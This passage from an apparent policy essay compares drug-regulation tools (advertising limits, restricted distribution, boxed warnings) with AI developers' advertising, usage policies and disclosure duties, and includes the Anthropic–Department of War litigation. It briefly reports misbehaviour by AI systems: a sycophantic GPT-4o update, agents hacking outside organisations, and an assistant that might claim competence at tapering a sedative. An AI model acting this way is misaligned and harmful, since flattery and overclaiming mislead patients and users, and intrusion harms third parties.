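The FTC has also narrowed its approach. In 2024 it barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool for generating customer reviews, on the theory that users could post fake ones. It set that order aside in December 2025. The FTC's complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself deceived anyone or had reason to know that its customers would. DiResta calls the current policy a "dual approach", under which the FTC pursues false claims about AI products but mostly does not act against their capabilities. So a developer is unlikely to face FTC action merely because its model can do something the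 developer never tested.

### When the advertisement names no use

DoNotPay got into trouble because it made a specific claim that the FTC could check. Makers of general-purpose models rarely need to make such claims. OpenAI, for example, calls GPT-6.2 Sol its "go-to model for everyday work". That description doesn't mention hiring or triage, but a recruiter could reasonably think it covers ranking CVs.

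In July 2026 the FTC proposed a way to read such general claims in a draft policy statement, which it wrote partly to challenge state AI laws. The draft starts from the idea that AI companies have presented their products as giving the best answers they can. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026), the draft cites the companies' own marketing as evidence. On this reading, a company deceives users if it secretly steers answers towards some other goal. In comments on the draft, Sayyed (2026) objects that inferring such a promise from general marketing goes beyond the FTC's established test for deception.

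The theory wouldn't help much with untested uses even if the FTC adopted it. DiResta explains that a wrong answer isn't deceptive by itself under the draft, though a company may deceive people by misrepresenting how likely wrong answers are. If the chat assistant gave the patient a dangerous schedule for coming off his sedative, OpenAI would have broken this rule only if it had misled him about the risk of error. The draft would still stop a company from relying on small print, because a disclosure has to be prominent enough to change what users expect.

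The FTC may soon know more about how developers advertise. It subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 after a series of safety incidents, and its requests include marketing materials, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

### OpenAI's health products

OpenAI makes more specific claims when it sells to patients and hospitals. In January, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) suggested that people use the new feature to understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan diet and exercise, and compare insurance, but stated that the feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. As evidence, the announcement cited feedback from more than 260 physicians and OpenAI's own HealthBench tests. When the feature reached American users more widely on 23 July, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) invited them to connect their medical records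 and Apple Health data, and led with comments from early users.

Physicians' feedback probably improves the answers, but it is evidence about how OpenAI developed the product. The comments show only that some early users liked it, as some also liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update. HealthBench grades the model's replies in sample conversations, most of them invented, and doesn't follow real patients. None of this shows what happens to patients who connect their records and act on what ChatGPT tells them.

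OpenAI advertises the version for hospitals more ambitiously. On 16 November, its *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced improved clinical answers, connections to other healthcare software, and "computer-use agents", which operate that software. The company promised that these would "get real work done". Pennic (2026) put "99% Clinical Safety Benchmarks" in the headline of *HLTH26*, a trade report on the launch. A hospital can tell little from such a score until it knows what the questions were, who graded the answers and what happened in the other 1%. Even a perfect score on clinical questions wouldn't show that an agent enters the right dose in the right patient's record.

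### Should developers advertise only what they have evaluated?

One possible rule would extend the drug ban to AI by letting developers advertise a model only for uses they have evaluated. People could still use the model as they like.

The rule would work fairly well for hospitals. A developer that wanted to sell them a model for triage would first have to run a trial with nurses and patients. It would have good reason to pay for the trial, because the results would apply only to its own model, so competitors couldn't rely on them the way generic drug makers rely on other companies' trials. If no developer advertised triage, a hospital building its own assistant would at least know not to assume that someone had tested that use. Developers could still send hospitals studies of other uses, with disclosures like those the FDA recommends, since hospitals employ people who can understand them.

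What the rule means for the patient depends on how broadly it defines a use. If "health questions" counts as one use, HealthBench might justify advertising ChatGPT for all of them, including his question about the sedative, even though medication questions are among the riskier ones. If each task counts separately, OpenAI would need evidence for every item on its list. Google's trial of a chatbot that helps people prepare for appointments, an example of such evidence, took six months to cover one use.

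Developers might respond to the rule by making their advertising vaguer. A company that couldn't claim its assistant was good at explaining test results could still say it helped with "life's questions", and buyers would learn less than before. European regulators may discourage this if they treat broad claims as covering high-risk uses, but that would affect only the uses the AI Act lists.

Someone would also have to judge the evaluations. When a drug company wants to advertise a new use, the FDA examines the trial first. No agency does this for AI, so developers would decide for themselves whether their evidence was good enough. The FTC could object only after the advertisement had run.

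An American version would also face the free-speech objection. A ban on any mention of untested uses would probably fail in court, since it would cover true statements such as "many of our customers use the assistant to plan meals". A ban on claiming without evidence that a model does a job well would be much more likely to survive, because such a claim is misleading when nobody knows whether it is true. DoNotPay had no evidence for its claims, unlike Amarin, which could at least point to a successful trial.

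The best version of the rule is therefore narrower. A developer that names a use where mistakes can seriously hurt people should have and publish evidence from that use, gathered with the kind of people who will rely on it. Uses such as writing recipes or party invitations need no such evidence. The FTC could require most of this under its existing powers, since it asked much the same of DoNotPay and Workado.

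Even that rule would not cover the way many people discover what a chat assistant can do. A drug company has to reach doctors through sales staff, journals or advertisements, but a user can ask the assistant directly. If the patient asks whether it can plan his way off the sedative, it may say yes, and he has no reason to doubt it. The assistant would then have recommended itself for a use that OpenAI never advertised.

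## Usage policies as limits on use

Besides keeping an untested use out of its advertising, a developer can forbid the use, or allow it only on conditions, through the usage policy that customers accept when they sign up. A drug manufacturer rarely has this kind of control. A pharmacy that orders gabapentin, for example, makes no promise to the manufacturer about which patients will take it or why.

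### How the policies work

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took its current form on 12 November 2026, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas. Anthropic forbids some uses outright, such as designing weapons, writing malware and predictive policing. It allows others on conditions in eleven areas, including medicine, law, hiring, credit and housing, where a bad recommendation could damage someone's health, income or legal rights.

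In those areas, a qualified person with the power to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone relies or acts on it. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI helped produce the recommendation. Anthropic considers reviewers qualified if they have the training or experience to judge the output and any licence the law requires, and it holds them responsible for the result.

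Anthropic does not require special review for general information, internal summaries or a few decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim. If the hospital's summarising tool ran on Claude, its summaries would not need this review, but a diagnosis it suggested would.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are looser on this point. They ban automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and list employment, medicine and law among those areas. They don't define who is fit to do the review, and they have no general rule that customers must tell the person affected.

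Contracts pass these terms down the supply chain. The software company that built the hospital's tool accepted OpenAI's policy when it opened its account, and it must write its own terms so that the hospital complies too. The nurse who uses the tool has probably read none of these terms. Databricks, a data company whose customers can use OpenAI's models, keeps a copy of OpenAI's 2025 policy in its own documentation. Anthropic applies its policy directly to the end users of products built on Claude but doesn't require the makers of those products to disclose that they use Claude, so people can be subject to Anthropic's rules without knowing that Anthropic is involved.

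The people the conditions protect usually have no contract with anyone in the chain. If a recruiter never tells the forty applicants that she used AI, she has broken Anthropic's rules. But Anthropic is the one that can act on the breach, and the applicants will probably never hear of it.

OpenAI once ran something closer to an approval system. Its policy changelog shows that in 2021 it set detailed requirements for particular kinds of application, and companies had to submit their products for review and wait for approval. In October 2022 it let them go ahead without waiting. On 9 November it stopped requiring them to register and began monitoring for violations instead. ChatGPT came out three weeks later. Nobody could have reviewed every use of a product that popular, but under the old system OpenAI knew what its customers were building. The new policy requires prior approval again for national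 security and law enforcement uses, and for companies that resell direct access to the models.

### Medical advice, hiring and legal work

Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 concentrates on automated decisions. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, and the policy it attached to the Llama 4 licence in April 2025 relies mostly on existing law.

| | Medical advice | Hiring | Legal work |
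|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools that advise others need a licensed professional | A human must review high-stakes actions | Tools that advise others need a licensed professional |
| Anthropic | Qualified reviewer, and the patient must know | Qualified reviewer, and applicants must know | Qualified reviewer, and the client must know |
| Google | Human supervision of decisions that harm people's rights | Same | Same |
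| Meta | No unlicensed practice | No unlawful discrimination | No unlicensed practice |

Anthropic requires the most of its customers. Meta's conditions add little to existing law, since practising medicine without a licence and discriminating against job applicants are already illegal in most places.

In October 2025, OpenAI's clause on professional advice banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Many users concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions, but it continued to, as *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* (Tom's Guide) explained. *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (Bloomberg Government) presents the clause as a way of shifting liability to users.

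The current wording bans "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others, so it doesn't apply to the patient who wants to come off his sedative, because he is asking for himself. Oddly, a start-up that built a sedative-withdrawal chatbot on GPT-6.2 Sol would need to involve a licensed professional, while ChatGPT can answer the same question without one, because the policy binds OpenAI's customers but not OpenAI.

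Anthropic's rules fit the patient badly too. Their list of medical uses includes stopping a medication or adjusting the dose, and they apply to anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation. Read literally, they require the patient to find a qualified reviewer before he relies on the answer. Anthropic more likely meant companies that advise other people. On either reading, nobody checks the schedule unless the patient takes it to his doctor.

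The recruiter could meet Anthropic's conditions with some effort. She has the experience to judge a ranking of CVs, and she would have to tell all forty applicants about the AI. But if she interviews the top five and never opens the other thirty-five CVs, she has reviewed only the AI's favourable judgments. OpenAI's rule is easier to satisfy formally, since she makes the final choice herself. The hiring experiments described earlier suggest that neither rule would protect the applicants much.

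The hospital has the least trouble complying. Setting triage priority is on Anthropic's list, and the nurse is a licensed, qualified reviewer. The hospital would have to tell arriving patients about the assistant, and a sign in the waiting room might be enough.

### Which restrictions resemble a drug label

A drug company can get a new use added to a drug's label by running a successful trial, so a fair test of any restriction in a usage policy is whether a successful trial would remove the reason for it.

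Most of them fail that test. OpenAI forbids political campaigning, real-money gambling and academic dishonesty, and a study showing that GPT-6.2 Astra writes excellent campaign leaflets would not lift the ban on campaigning. Anthropic's ban on erotic chats reflects ethical concerns, reputational concerns or both. OpenAI also bars customers from using its models' output to train competing ones. The company says this is for safety, because training on output can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards, but the ban also protects its business.

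Other restrictions come from law. OpenAI forbids inferring people's emotions at work or in school except for medical or safety reasons, a rule that closely follows a ban in the EU AI Act. According to its changelog, OpenAI updated its usage policies "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, four days before the Act's first bans took effect.

The conditions on medicine and hiring come closest to a label, because a developer that knew its model ranked applicants fairly would have less reason to require a reviewer. Even these conditions may not depend only on how well the model performs, since many countries reserve some medical and legal work for licence holders however well a machine does it, and some people think a person should make such decisions regardless. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states what evidence would be enough to drop the requirement.

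A drug company may promote a drug only for the uses on its label, whereas an AI developer allows any use its policy doesn't mention. A customer who finds no rule against a use therefore can't tell from the policy whether the model works for it.

### Drugs with conditions attached

In drug regulation, the closest equivalent to a conditional use is restricted distribution. A 2007 law lets the FDA require a "risk evaluation and mitigation strategy" for a drug with serious risks, and the strictest of these programmes control who may handle the drug.

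Xyrem, the narcolepsy drug that Alfred Caronia sold, is available only through a restricted distribution programme. Its active ingredient is the sedative GHB, which people also take to get high and which criminals have used to drug victims. Doctors and patients must enrol before treatment starts, and only certified pharmacies may dispense the drug, after counselling the patient. If the manufacturer ships it outside the programme, the FDA can treat the drug as misbranded and seek fines.

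The FDA places the legal duty on the manufacturer, which passes the conditions on to doctors and pharmacies much as OpenAI passes its terms to the hospital. Unlike OpenAI, the manufacturer can't drop the conditions to win a customer. The FDA also has to consider whether a programme makes it too hard for patients to get the drug, and it can end a programme when the evidence changes. For years, American pharmacies could not dispense the schizophrenia drug clozapine without a record of the patient's blood tests. The FDA decided in 2025 that the programme was no longer necessary.

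These programmes rarely restrict which illnesses doctors can prescribe a drug for. When thalidomide returned to the American market in 1998, the FDA had approved it only for a complication of leprosy. Because the drug causes severe birth defects, patients had to register and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests, but doctors could still prescribe it for other illnesses. Most of the prescriptions went to people with cancer, a use the FDA did not approve until 2006.

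Anthropic has a similar verification programme for cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which qualifying customers can apply for looser safeguards. A hospital might apply in the same way before using a model for triage, showing who will review the model's suggestions and how the hospital will count errors. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic currently asks hospitals to do this.

### Detection, closed accounts and appeals

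Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026).

| 2025 | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July to December | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 |

About one banned user in twenty appealed in the first half of the year, and fewer did in the second. Many of the accounts may have belonged to spammers who opened another one instead of appealing. Anthropic reversed about 3% of the bans that people appealed. That could mean that it bans accurately or that it reviews appeals quickly and sceptically, and the figures don't show which.

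The totals also cover every kind of violation, including using Claude from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, so they don't show whether Anthropic has ever closed an account because a recruiter skipped the human review. Anthropic would have trouble detecting that violation. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists automated systems and user reports as two ways of detecting violations. An automated system can recognise a request for malware from its text, but a recruiter who skips the review sends the same CVs and the same request as one who does it, because the review happens after the answer arrives. Applicants could report the recruiter, but only if they knew she had skipped the review.

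Developers can enforce bans much better than conditions, but conditions matter more for untested uses. Training the assistant to refuse to screen CVs would be easier to enforce, but it would also stop recruiters who use the assistant carefully. A milder option is to have the assistant ask whether a person will read every CV, which would at least remind the recruiter of the rule.

Outsiders know little about how other developers enforce their rules. Kevin Klyman, a researcher at Stanford, compared the policies of thirty developers in 2024 and found 127 different restrictions, but the companies rarely explained how they enforced them. OpenAI warns that people who break its rules may lose access, and promises that users can appeal.

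### Open-weight models

A developer can't enforce its usage policy by cutting off access once someone has downloaded the model. If the hospital ran Llama on its own computers, which it might prefer because patients' records would never leave the building, Meta could sue for breach of the licence, but only if it learned of the breach.

Some open-weight developers don't try to restrict use. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that permits any use. A customer who dislikes one developer's conditions can switch to such a model, though it may be weaker. This limits what any usage policy can achieve, including the conditions on triage and hiring.

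### Anthropic and the Department of War

The argument over who may set these limits went to court in 2026. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept two bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

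Anthropic defended its ban on fully autonomous weapons by arguing that today's models are not reliable enough for them, and its ban on mass domestic surveillance by arguing that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. Better evidence of reliability could therefore end the weapons ban, much as new evidence can change a drug's label, but the surveillance ban would remain however well Claude did the work.

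In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems created a supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days. The department also barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

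The department's complaint was about control. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department had said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, and that President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy. The complaint has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and Congress and the courts already decide what the military may lawfully do. An officer also can't stop during an operation to ask whether a supplier considers a weapon autonomous.

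Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its views. It told the court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also noted that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity.

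Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that the department chose a rarely used supply chain statute over the ordinary ways of ending its contract with Anthropic. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere. Barring contractors from using the supplier goes further, because it penalises the supplier for having offered those terms.

Two courts reached opposite results. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth had relied on two statutes, each of which led to a separate case. In California, a federal judge blocked one designation in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic right after the designation, writing "we are very close here", which made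 it hard to believe that officials saw the company as a saboteur.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. heard the challenge to the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the ban while the case went on. It considered a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" less serious than having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September it ruled for the department, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

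On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the September ruling still lets the Pentagon exclude Claude.

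### Should a private company set the limits?

Drug companies have imposed similar limits. In 2011 American prisons were starting to use the sedative pentobarbital for executions, a use no regulator had approved. Its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, objected and changed its distribution so that prisons could not order the drug. Pfizer restricted its own products in 2016 to keep them out of executions. Both companies acted out of conscience and concern for their reputations. The FDA had earlier declined to intervene against execution drugs, and the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts could not force it to.

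Most people would accept that a company may refuse to supply a product for a use that it considers wrong or that it thinks the product can't perform safely. Safety is a particularly strong reason for refusing in the case of AI, because the developer usually knows more than the buyer about how its model fails. If Anthropic believes that Claude would pick the wrong targets, selling Claude for target selection would be irresponsible.

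Customers and the public have no say in usage policies. OpenAI's changelog lists fourteen revisions since February 2021. OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners case by case, and Anthropic can write different terms for governments if it judges the safeguards adequate. Meta's Llama policy forbids military use, but in November 2024 the company opened the models to American defence agencies and their contractors. Companies can forbid a use to one customer and allow it to another without publishing their reasons, and they can drop a restriction to win a large contract.

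Private limits also work only if other suppliers impose similar ones. OpenAI's current policy is much like Anthropic's two bans, since it requires human judgement over the use of force and restricts mass domestic surveillance. But if the department could find one capable model without such terms, the limits would not change what the military did.

Legislation would solve that problem. If Congress banned mass surveillance with AI, or required human approval for lethal strikes, the rule would bind the department whichever model it bought, and the department could not object that a vendor was making policy. The department already has its own directive requiring human judgement over the use of force, but it can rewrite that directive at any time. The EU has outlawed some of the uses that OpenAI forbids, including reading employees' emotions, so OpenAI's ban on that use has more authority than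 its ban on gambling.

Legislatures are too slow to do this for every untested use, and the restricted drug programmes are a better model for most of them. A developer could propose the conditions, as drug companies do, and a regulator could check that they are based on evidence, publish its reasons and hear appeals from customers. The regulator would also have to drop conditions that a good trial had made unnecessary. Bans based purely on ethics should be left to legislatures or to each company's own judgment, because no trial could settle them.

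Until someone builds such a system, the developers' conditions are better than nothing, and some impose requirements before the law does. Anthropic already requires employers to tell applicants about the AI, a year before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to hiring. But applicants cannot enforce that requirement, and OpenAI, whose assistant the recruiter uses, has no equivalent.

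## Passing warnings and information along the supply chain

A hospital can learn from a usage policy that a qualified person must check the triage assistant's suggestions, but not which patients the assistant tends to misjudge. To check them well, the nurse needs to know what the developer tested, where the model failed and whether it has changed since. The developer can test triage or warn about it only if it knows that hospitals use its model for triage.

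Voluntary guidance already asks for some of this information sharing. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to report the risks they find to the companies that build on their models. It also recommends that each party take on the tasks for which it has much better information than the others. For example, OpenAI would describe how its model fails in general, and a hospital using the model would count errors among its own patients.

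Developers and deployers can each have information the other lacks, as an experiment with a vending machine shows. Anthropic had Claude run one in its own offices, where it lost money. With a better model and a second AI acting as chief executive, it did much better. The same system then ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses the case to argue that agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) widen the gaps between what developers, downstream providers and deployers know. Anthropic could honestly have given a favourable report of its second office trial, and only the newspaper could have corrected it with what happened there.

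### Labels that warn against unapproved uses

A drug's label can warn about a use that the FDA has not approved. Under 21 CFR 201.57(c)(6), the FDA may require such a warning if doctors commonly prescribe the drug for that use and this carries a "clinically significant risk or hazard". The manufacturer must also add a warning about a serious harm once there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes it, even if this has not been proven. So a company that is barred from promoting a drug for an illness may still have to warn doctors about the dangers of prescribing it for that illness.

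The FDA did this with antipsychotics, which treat schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Doctors were also giving them to older people with dementia who had become agitated or aggressive, a use the FDA had not approved. In April 2005 the agency announced the results of 17 placebo-controlled trials in 5,106 such patients, most of them followed for about ten weeks. About 4.5% of those taking the drugs died during a typical trial, compared with 2.6% of those on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 50 people treated. Most of the deaths came from heart problems or infections such as pneumonia.

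The FDA ordered a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, which manufacturers print inside a black border at the top of the label. It warns of the increased risk of death and states that the FDA has not approved the drugs for these patients. The warning initially covered only the newer antipsychotics, and the FDA extended it to the older ones in 2008.

Most trials were too small to show that the drugs raised the risk of death. *Risk of Death With Atypical Antipsychotic Drug Treatment for Dementia* (Schneider, Dagerman and Insel, 2005) pooled 15 trials, nine of them unpublished, and counted 118 deaths among 3,353 patients on the drugs and 40 among 1,757 on placebo. A doctor with twenty frail patients expects some to die, so even a careful one could not have noticed the difference. The triage nurse is in much the same position if her AI assistant occasionally misses a heart attack.

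Doctors partly responded to the warning. In *Impact of FDA Black Box Advisory on Antipsychotic Medication Use*, Dorsey, Rabbani and colleagues (2010) found that American doctors' use of the newer drugs for dementia had been growing by 16% a year and fell by 19% in the year after the warning. In Canada, where the results were weaker, Valiyeva, Herrmann and colleagues (2008) found that each of three warnings issued between 2002 and 2005 slowed the growth in prescribing to Ontario's older dementia patients, but the prescribing rate was still 20% higher in early 2007 than in 2002. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who missed the warnings, so other news about the drugs may explain some of the change.

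Antipsychotic prescribing in American nursing homes fell further after 2012, when the government began publishing each home's rate of use. Some of this decline was probably not real, because the published rate left out residents with schizophrenia, and federal investigators later found homes that had recorded that diagnosis without evidence. Use of mood stabilisers rose over the same period, so some doctors may have replaced one off-label drug with another with even less evidence behind it.

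A warning evidently changes what doctors do, but it does little to help a night-shift nurse who has an aggressive patient and nothing else to offer. A warning can also remain after a successful trial. In 2023 the FDA approved the antipsychotic brexpiprazole for agitation in Alzheimer's disease but kept the boxed warning on its label.

### What the AI Act requires developers to disclose

The AI Act has a loose equivalent of such warnings. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe foreseeable misuse that could endanger people's health, safety or rights. That rule does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it covers finished systems. The main rule for the models they are built on is Article 53, which already applies.

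*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a developer to give companies that build on its model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". The minimum list in Annex XII requires much less. It includes the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date, number of parameters, accepted formats and some facts about its training data, but has no entry for test results or known failures. Developers must record their evaluation results, but this article requires them to share these only with the AI Office and national authorities, and only on request.

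The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, includes a form for this documentation. Most large developers have signed the Code, though Meta refused.

| Information | Authorities, on request | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes |
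| How the developer cleaned and filtered its data | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer looked for bias in its data | Yes | No |
| Evaluation results | Yes, under Article 53 | Not on the form |

The form lets a developer describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, with a recommended length of 200 words. The hospital would learn nothing about triage from one of the sample entries for intended uses, "variety of natural language tasks".

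The bias entry matters most to a company that builds a tool for screening CVs. In Punzi and colleagues' hypothetical system, the model extracts facts from the CVs before it scores anyone, so any mistake it makes in reading CVs with unusual layouts carries through to the scores. The company can look for such errors itself, but it starts without knowing which ones the developer has already found.

Signatories also promise to answer a downstream provider's further questions, normally within 14 days, if the provider needs the answers to understand the model's limits or comply with the Act. This is probably the most useful commitment in the chapter, because the hospital could ask whether OpenAI has ever tested GPT-6.2 Sol on triage and what happened. OpenAI could withhold trade secrets, but it would be hard to argue that never having tested the model on triage is a trade secret.

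The recruiter's employer has a weaker claim to this information, because Article 53 protects companies that build AI systems and the employer has only bought a subscription. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model may also receive less information, because the Act exempts developers from these documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover models powerful enough to pose large-scale risks.

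### Withholding information after a ban

The 2026 amendment specified the help a company must give when someone else turns its system into a high-risk one. Under the European Commission's consolidated *Article 25*, dated 27 July 2026, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give the new provider access for testing. An employer that became a provider by using a chat assistant to rank CVs would need this help.

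The employer may not get this information, because the amendment kept the exemption for providers that have clearly ruled out high-risk use. If OpenAI banned the use of ChatGPT for hiring, it could lawfully choose not to disclose failures it already knew about.

A better rule than the exemption would excuse the original provider from giving technical access but still require it to disclose serious failures it knows about. A company that has told customers not to do something should not have to prepare a compliance file for those who do it anyway, and handing over documents might look like consent. Warnings are different, because American drug law can require them even for uses a manufacturer has not sold its product for. The makers of antipsychotics could not avoid the boxed warning by pointing out that they had never sold the drugs for dementia.

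The hospital is better placed because it rents a model and builds its own system. The amended paragraph 4 expressly covers companies that supply an AI model for use in a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. A ban on high-risk use does not exempt the supplier, and the exception for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models.

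In practice, the hospital still needs OpenAI to sign. A developer that did not want the paperwork could refuse to sell for triage, and a single hospital has little bargaining power. The rules on trade secrets are also unclear, because paragraph 5 protects them under paragraphs 2 and 3, but paragraph 3 does not concern information sharing. Lawmakers may have meant paragraph 4.

The EU has postponed Article 25 along with other high-risk rules (amending regulation, EUR-Lex), so the hospital cannot rely on the article until those rules start.

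### What the AI Office has asked for

Until then, the AI Office can enforce only the developers' own duties. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce those duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later listed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" among the subjects, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

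The last item suggests that the Office expects developers to know something about their customers' uses. It also seems to expect more than developers volunteer, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed some documents and the Office judged them insufficient. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reports that an official had complained in March that larger developers were hesitant to share information while some smaller ones were forthcoming.

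But Virkkunen was speaking after AI agents had hacked into outside organisations during the summer, and none of the reported topics concerns what developers tell a hospital or an employer. Someone may have to bring that subject to the Office's attention by complaining. The Office has opened a complaints channel for downstream providers, which the hospital could use if OpenAI ignored its questions about triage. The hospital would have to identify itself, provide supporting information and explain why it qualifies. The Office promises confidentiality, but a customer that depends on one supplier may still hesitate to complain.

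### When the tested model disappears

Information about a model goes out of date when the model changes. A developer may change a model but keep its name, or withdraw it and offer a successor. Business customers who use an API can often choose a dated version that stays the same until the developer retires it. People using a chat assistant usually have no such choice, so OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 reached them without their choosing it.

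Changes to a model can break software that used to work with it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in extra formatting marks. The code itself was not necessarily worse, but any software that ran the answers unedited would have failed. A change in how the model words "urgent" could have a similar effect at the hospital.

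Developers give customers little notice before they withdraw a model. Anthropic has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users after complaints. Google's trial of its appointment chatbot ran for six months, so a hospital that needed a similar trial of a replacement model could not finish it in 60 days.

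Drug makers face stricter rules. An American manufacturer must get FDA approval before selling a drug made by a substantially changed process, but can report minor changes once a year. It must also generally tell the FDA six months before it stops making certain critical medicines. Signatories of the EU's Code must update their documentation when a model changes and keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. They do not promise to keep the earlier model running, so the hospital could have records of a model that nobody can use.

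If OpenAI retires the model inside a triage assistant, the hospital could also lose its exemption from the high-risk rules. The exemption covers systems already in use when those rules start, and replacing the model may well count as a significant design change, which would end it. The hospital could then come under the full rules because of OpenAI's decision.

The written agreements that Article 25(4) will require are a good place for a remedy. A developer could promise to keep a version available for as long as the hospital needs to test its replacement, and to list the tasks on which the new version does worse. The hospital would keep a fixed set of past cases and run both versions on them. The FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices get advance approval for a plan that lists the changes they expect to make and how they will test each one.

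### Disclaimers in the answer itself

None of these documents reaches the patient who wants to come off his sedative. The only warning he is likely to read is one in the chat assistant's answer, and medical disclaimers in such answers have become rare. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to successive models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found a disclaimer in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 models and 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. In the models' interpretations of 1,500 medical images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, the rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Disclaimers were also rarer in answers about emergencies and drug interactions than in answers about mental health.

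The researchers counted as disclaimers only statements that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice. An answer that urged the patient to call his doctor would have counted as having no disclaimer, so the fall in disclaimers doesn't mean that models stopped recommending doctors. Developers may also have had decent reasons to drop a sentence that most users had learned to skip.

A general disclaimer is a poor substitute for a label warning. The boxed warning on antipsychotics identifies the patients at risk and the danger they face. "I am not a doctor" applies equally to an answer about sunburn and one about stopping a benzodiazepine. A patient stopping a benzodiazepine needs a warning about seizures and about how fast he can safely stop. Unlike a printed leaflet, a model can give that warning when he asks. A fair measure of progress would therefore be how often answers include the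 specific warning a pharmacist would give, which the disclaimer study didn't test.

### Telling the developer about a new use

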